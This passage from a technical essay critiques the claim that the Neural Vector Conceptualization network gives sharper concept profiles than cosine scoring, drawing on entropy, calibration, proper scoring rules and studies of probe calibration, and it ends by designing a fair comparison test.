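Schwarzenberg and colleagues base the claim on plots of the raw scores for one word, "listening", and give no entropy value for either method. In the plots, the cosines range from about −0.2 to 0.5, and most of the network's outputs lie close to zero. The appendix adds network profiles for "mafioso", "Jealousy" and "Berlin", but not their cosine profiles. The instructions for their published code, *Neural Vector Conceptualization (NVC)* (2019), describe a notebook that displays the profiles and reports results, but no entropy calculation.

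A plot of raw scores can be misleading about entropy, which depends on the normalised weights. Suppose the ten highest outputs for "listening" average 0.08 and the other 627 are all equally small. Dividing every output by the sum gives:

| Output for each of the other 627 concepts | Weight of the top ten | Effective number (exponential of entropy) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 93% | 18 |
| 0.0019 | 40% | 233 |

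Both of these small outputs look like zero on a scale that ends at 0.16. For comparison, 637 cosines normally distributed around zero have an effective number of about 240 after the negative ones are dropped. If more than half of the cosines are positive, the number is higher. The plots therefore don't show whether the network is more than ten times as sharp as the cosine profile or hardly sharper at all.

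A network trained on these labels would also produce outputs near zero if it had learned nothing about individual words. The data contain 524 negative examples for every positive one, so a word has on average 637/525 ≈ 1.2 labels. A readout that ignores the embedding and is penalised for errors in both directions does best by giving every concept its frequency in the data, which averages 1/525 ≈ 0.0019. Its raw profile has values near zero, but dividing them by their sum gives close to the most diffuse profile possible, because all the weights are similar.

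The description of the training objective leaves it somewhat unclear how strongly training pushed the network's outputs towards zero. Schwarzenberg and colleagues name categorical cross-entropy, which in its usual form is −Σ tᵢ ln pᵢ, where tᵢ is 1 for the word's concepts and 0 for the rest. Concepts with tᵢ = 0 add nothing to this sum, so a network with independent sigmoids would minimise it by outputting 1 for every concept. The published profiles are very different from this. The software may have first divided the outputs by their sum, as some libraries do, or used the version of the objective that also penalises false positives. If it divided the outputs by their sum, training would determine only their relative size, and an output of 0.16 could not be read as a probability.

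Even if the network's entropy is much lower, the comparison does not show why. NVC differs from cosine scoring in three ways: it learns from labels, it is nonlinear, and it passes its scores through a sigmoid. The sigmoid alone could account for much of the visual contrast. Replacing each cosine by

σ(11.5 · cosine − 7.4)

turns cosines of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.16, 0.019 and 0.002. A cosine profile converted this way would also have a few peaks of up to 0.16 and hundreds of values near zero, with the concepts in exactly the same order as before.

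A better argument for Schwarzenberg and colleagues' network is which concepts it selects and rejects. It gave low scores to "personality", "finding", "filling", "great" and "work", which have little to do with "listening" even though their vectors are close to its vector. Cosine scoring cannot reject a concept whose vector is close, or select one whose vector is far away. The two methods' top-ten lists shared only "sound", "song" and "tune". Schwarzenberg and colleagues also compared each method's top 25 concepts by hand and found the network's more fitting, although it rejected some reasonable concepts, including "speaker" and "phone". This is evidence that the network ranks concepts better, at least for this word. But a learned linear readout can also reject a nearby concept, as the earlier example with "food" showed, so the result does not show that nonlinearity is needed. The paper also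 gives no F1 scores for the cosine method.

No later study seems to have measured the difference in entropy. In *Cross-lingual Neural Vector Conceptualization*, Raithel and Schwarzenberg (2019) trained the network on a language with many labels and applied it to word vectors from another language in an aligned space (the published code, *cross nvc* (2019), uses English and Chinese). They report that the network activated meaningful concepts without retraining, but this finding concerns which concepts were activated, not how concentrated the activations were.

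A more recent method, which learns new concept directions for CLIP, suggests that learned concept scores need not be sharp (*Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, 2026). The researchers multiplied each concept's score for an image by its score for a class, and counted the concept as active if the product exceeded 0.01. The average concept was active for 516 images. The researchers consider such dense profiles natural for CLIP and do not try to make them sparse, because their explanations use only the highest-ranked concepts. They do not compare this density with that of a cosine profile.

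### Calibration

In weather forecasting, an 80% chance of rain is a sharper forecast than a 50% chance, but it is better only if it rains on about 80% of the days given that forecast. This agreement between stated probabilities and outcomes is called calibration. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, define it as a joint property of the forecasts and the outcomes, whereas sharpness depends on the forecasts alone. They recommend maximising sharpness subject to calibration.

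A simulation in their paper shows why both are needed. In each of 10,000 rounds, a number μ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the outcome is drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1. The ideal forecaster knows μ and states exactly this distribution. The "climatological" forecaster ignores μ and always states the overall distribution of outcomes, which has mean 0 and variance 2. Another of their examples is a forecaster who gets the sign wrong and states a mean of −μ. The figures for this forecaster are calculated, while the others come from the simulation:

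| Forecaster | Outcomes inside the central 50% interval | Width of the interval | Average log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 51.2% | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Climatological | 51.3% | 1.91 | 1.75 |
| Wrong sign | 24% | 1.35 | 3.42 |

The log loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The first two forecasters are equally reliable by the interval test, and the one with the narrower interval has the lower loss. The forecaster with the wrong sign is exactly as sharp as the ideal one but has by far the highest loss.

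Matching the outcomes on average is too weak a test of calibration. Gneiting and colleagues show that a forecaster can pass it and still be sharper than the ideal forecaster. Suppose half of the words in a collection refer to animals and half to objects, and the embeddings don't indicate which. A readout that picks one of the two at random and gives it all the weight will give each an average weight of 0.5, which matches the proportions in the collection. But when it gives "animal" a weight of 1, it is right only half the time. A stricter test is therefore needed, which checks whether concepts given a weight of 0.8, for example, apply about 80% of the time.

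Concept profiles are calibrated against labels, which are sometimes wrong. If a taxonomy omits "animal" for a third of all birds, a readout calibrated to it gives birds about 0.67 for "animal". That value correctly predicts the taxonomy's labels, but it is too low because all birds are animals. It also may not match what the language model represents. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026), which reads from activations whether a statement is true, false or neither, states that calibration lets the outputs be interpreted as probabilities of the labels but does not prove that they are the model's own degrees of belief.

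### A word with two senses

Suppose "seal" means the animal in half of its uses and a closure in the other half. One readout of its fixed word vector gives the two senses weights of 0.98 and 0.02, and another gives both 0.5. If we pick a use of the word at random and score each readout by the log loss on the sense that applies, the expected losses are

−½ ln 0.98 − ½ ln 0.02 = 1.97

for the sharp profile and

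−½ ln 0.5 − ½ ln 0.5 = 0.69

for the equal one. The sharp profile has an effective number of 1.10, compared with 2, but its loss is almost three times as high. It is nearly perfect when the animal sense applies, with a loss of 0.02, and that does not make up for a loss of 3.91 when the other sense applies.

Log loss is a proper score, which means that the expected loss is lowest when the weights equal the true probabilities. For true probabilities qᵢ and stated weights pᵢ, the expected loss is

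−Σ qᵢ ln pᵢ = −Σ qᵢ ln qᵢ + Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ/pᵢ).

The first term on the right is the entropy of the true probabilities, which is the same for every readout. The second term is never negative and is zero only if p = q. It is 1.27 for the sharp profile of "seal".

If a readout is fully calibrated, its average log loss equals the average entropy of its profiles. A loss well above the entropy means that the profiles are sharper than the readout's results justify. For "seal", the equal profile has an entropy and a loss of 0.69, while the sharp profile has an entropy of 0.10 and a loss of 1.97. Between two calibrated readouts, the one with the lower average entropy also has the lower average loss, so sharpness is an advantage in that case.

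How sharp a readout should be depends on the information in the embedding. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014) add in *Probabilistic Forecasting* that forecasters should maximise sharpness based on the available information. The fixed vector for "seal" contains no information about any particular sentence, so equal weights are the best a readout can do. The activation of "seal" in "under the ice swam a seal" can reflect the words before it. If the animal sense applies in 98% of such contexts, weights of 0.98 and 0.02 have an expected loss of 0.10, compared with 0.69 for equal weights.

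Fixed vectors seem to encode whether a word is ambiguous. Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019), in *Probing for Semantic Classes*, used manual annotations in Wikipedia to label word senses with broad semantic classes. A classifier could accurately predict from a word's vector alone whether the word had one sense or several. The vectors represented frequent senses well and rare ones poorly. A profile with two peaks can therefore accurately describe the vector of a word with two common senses. If one of the two senses is rare, a single peak may describe the vector accurately but leave out that sense.

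Each use of "seal" has only one of its two senses, but concepts in a long list often apply together. A turtle is certainly both a reptile and an animal, so ideal sigmoid outputs are 1 for those two concepts and 0 for everything else. These outputs contain no uncertainty, and their log loss summed over all concepts is 0. Normalising them gives weights of 0.5 and 0.5 and an effective number of 2, the same as for the ambiguous word. The principle of maximising sharpness therefore applies to how close each separate output is to 0 or 1, and is not a reason to prefer a profile with fewer concepts when several are correct.

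### Changing sharpness without changing the ranking

As the previous section showed, the temperature can make the same scores look sharp or diffuse. If a softmax gives weights pᵢ at a temperature of 1, the weights at temperature T are proportional to pᵢ^(1/T). Suppose a word has three senses with true probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a readout gets them exactly right at T = 1:

| Temperature | Weights | Effective number | Entropy | Expected log loss |
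|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.87, 0.11, 0.02 | 1.58 | 0.45 | 1.49 |
| 1 | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 2.80 | 1.03 | 1.03 |
| 4 | 0.37, 0.33, 0.30 | 2.99 | 1.09 | 1.07 |

Every row ranks the concepts in the same order, so any measure based on rank, such as whether the right concept is among the top three, gives the same result. Entropy and loss are equal only at T = 1. At T = 0.25, the readout is highly overconfident. At T = 4, the loss is slightly below the entropy, a sign that the profile is too diffuse.

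Comparisons of learned and untrained readouts can avoid the problem by using a proper score. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) compares the learned tuned lens with the untrained logit lens by their perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. In the language model BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had substantially lower perplexity. This favours the learned readout whether or not its predictions were more concentrated, because excessive sharpness would have raised its perplexity.

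### How well calibrated are learned readouts?

Learned readouts can rank examples well while giving poor probabilities. The usual measure of this problem is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, we sort the predictions into bins, such as 0.7 to 0.8, and find the gap in each bin between the average prediction and the share that were correct. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin.

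In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), linear readouts were good at ranking correct medical statements above incorrect ones, but their mean ECE over 16 combinations of language model and style of language was 0.341, so an output could be off by about a third on average. Two corrections fitted to labelled data reduced this error. Platt scaling, which replaces a score s with σ(as + b) and fits only a and b, reduced the mean to 0.135. Isotonic regression, which can fit any rising step function, reduced it only to 0.234, probably because it overfitted the small sample. Even after Platt scaling, 15 of the 16 combinations had an ECE above 0.05, the conventional limit for good calibration.

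Other readouts need little correction. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), language models answered questions about future events and stated their confidence, while a readout of their activations predicted whether each answer would prove correct. The readout and the stated confidence had almost the same AUC, about 0.76, but the readout's ECE was 0.044 compared with 0.093 for the stated confidence. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.93 were right only 70% of the time. On questions from two other news sources, the readout's ECE rose to 0.064 and 0.140, but both were still lower than the ECE of the stated confidence. Methods that rank answers about equally well can therefore differ by a factor of two in calibration error, and good calibration on one set of texts does not guarantee it on another.

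Nonlinear readouts may be more prone to false confidence. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) compares readouts that predict a model's confidence or whether its answers are correct, using 600 training and 400 test examples per domain and averaging over five language models. Linear readouts had the lowest calibration error, and networks with one or two hidden layers had substantially higher error in every domain. The researchers attribute this to overfitting on small training sets. NVC had far more data, with over 100,000 pairs of words and concepts, so its network may not overfit in the same way.

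Schwarzenberg and colleagues do not report their network's calibration. Calibrated outputs above 0.5 should be right more than half the time, and the network's weighted precision is 0.43. This may not mean the network is overconfident, because the weighted average probably counts precision as 0 for concepts that never reached the 0.5 cut-off, which would lower it even if the outputs were accurate. A better check would be to add up the outputs for each test word. If the network is calibrated to its labels, these sums should average close to 1.2, the mean number of labels per word in the data.

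### Designing a fair test

A fair test of the NVC claim has to separate the effects that the original comparison combined. Four readouts of the same embeddings, scoring the same list of concepts, would do this:

| Readout | Uses labelled examples | Fits weights | Nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the vector of the concept's name | no | no | no |
| Cosine with the average of labelled examples | yes | no | no |
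| Learned linear readout | yes | yes | no |
| Network, as in NVC | yes | yes | yes |

Each row adds one thing to the row above it. If the linear readout is as sharp and accurate as the network, the network's nonlinearity adds nothing. If the average of labelled examples does as well as both, fitting weights is unnecessary too.

All four sets of scores then need the same conversion to probabilities. One option is a version of Platt scaling,

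pᵢ = σ(a sᵢ + bᵢ),

with one positive scale a for each readout and one constant bᵢ for each concept, since some concepts are more common than others. The words used to fit these numbers must be separate from both the training words and the test words. The study of belief stability follows this order, with its calibration model fitted on a separate part of the data. Cosine scoring also gets to use labels at this step. That is intentional, because it removes the advantage that the network gets merely from knowing how rare the concepts are.

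The test should include log loss, calibration error and two kinds of sharpness. The first is the binary entropy of each output, summed over the concepts, which measures how certain the readout is. For calibrated outputs, its average equals the average log loss. The second is the effective number of the normalised profile, which measures how many concepts share the weight. Sharper learned readouts would be meaningful if their outputs had both lower entropy and lower log loss. If calibration removed the difference between cosine and the learned readouts, the contrast in the "listening" plot would have come from the sigmoid.

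The test also needs the random baselines from the previous section. When the labels are shuffled, the calibrated outputs should all revert to the concept frequencies, so the effective number should be near its maximum. A readout that still gives sharp profiles for shuffled labels or random vectors is overfitted or badly calibrated.

The last part of the test uses embeddings whose contents are known in advance. Schwarzenberg and colleagues did something close to this, moving in small steps from the vector for "listening" to the one for "speaking" and finding that five selected concepts changed steadily. A similar path from "turtle" to "truck" could be used to check concentration. If each word has exactly one concept on the list, the effective number should be 1 at both ends, about 1.65 when the mixture is 80% turtle, and 2 at the midpoint. A readout that stays near 1 and then switches abruptly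 from "reptile" to "vehicle" is too sharp, while one that gives 40 all along the path is too diffuse.

Even a good readout can give lower raw outputs for a mixture. Suppose a linear readout scores "reptile" at 4 for "turtle" and −6 for "truck", with the scores reversed for "vehicle". At the midpoint between the two word embeddings, both concepts score −1, so their sigmoid outputs are 0.27, compared with 0.98 for the right concept at either end. The concepts have the correct relative weights, but both outputs are low enough that neither concept seems likely to apply. It would also be useful to test ambiguous words, because their mixtures occur naturally.

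For models that embed whole texts or images, mixing the inputs is safer than mixing the vectors, because an averaged vector may be unlike any embedding the model produces, as the earlier experiment with two images on one canvas suggests. The paragraphs that Hazenoot and colleagues assembled from known numbers of relevant sentences avoid this problem. The same design, with sentences on two topics instead of one, could test whether a profile's concentration follows the proportions of the two topics in the text.
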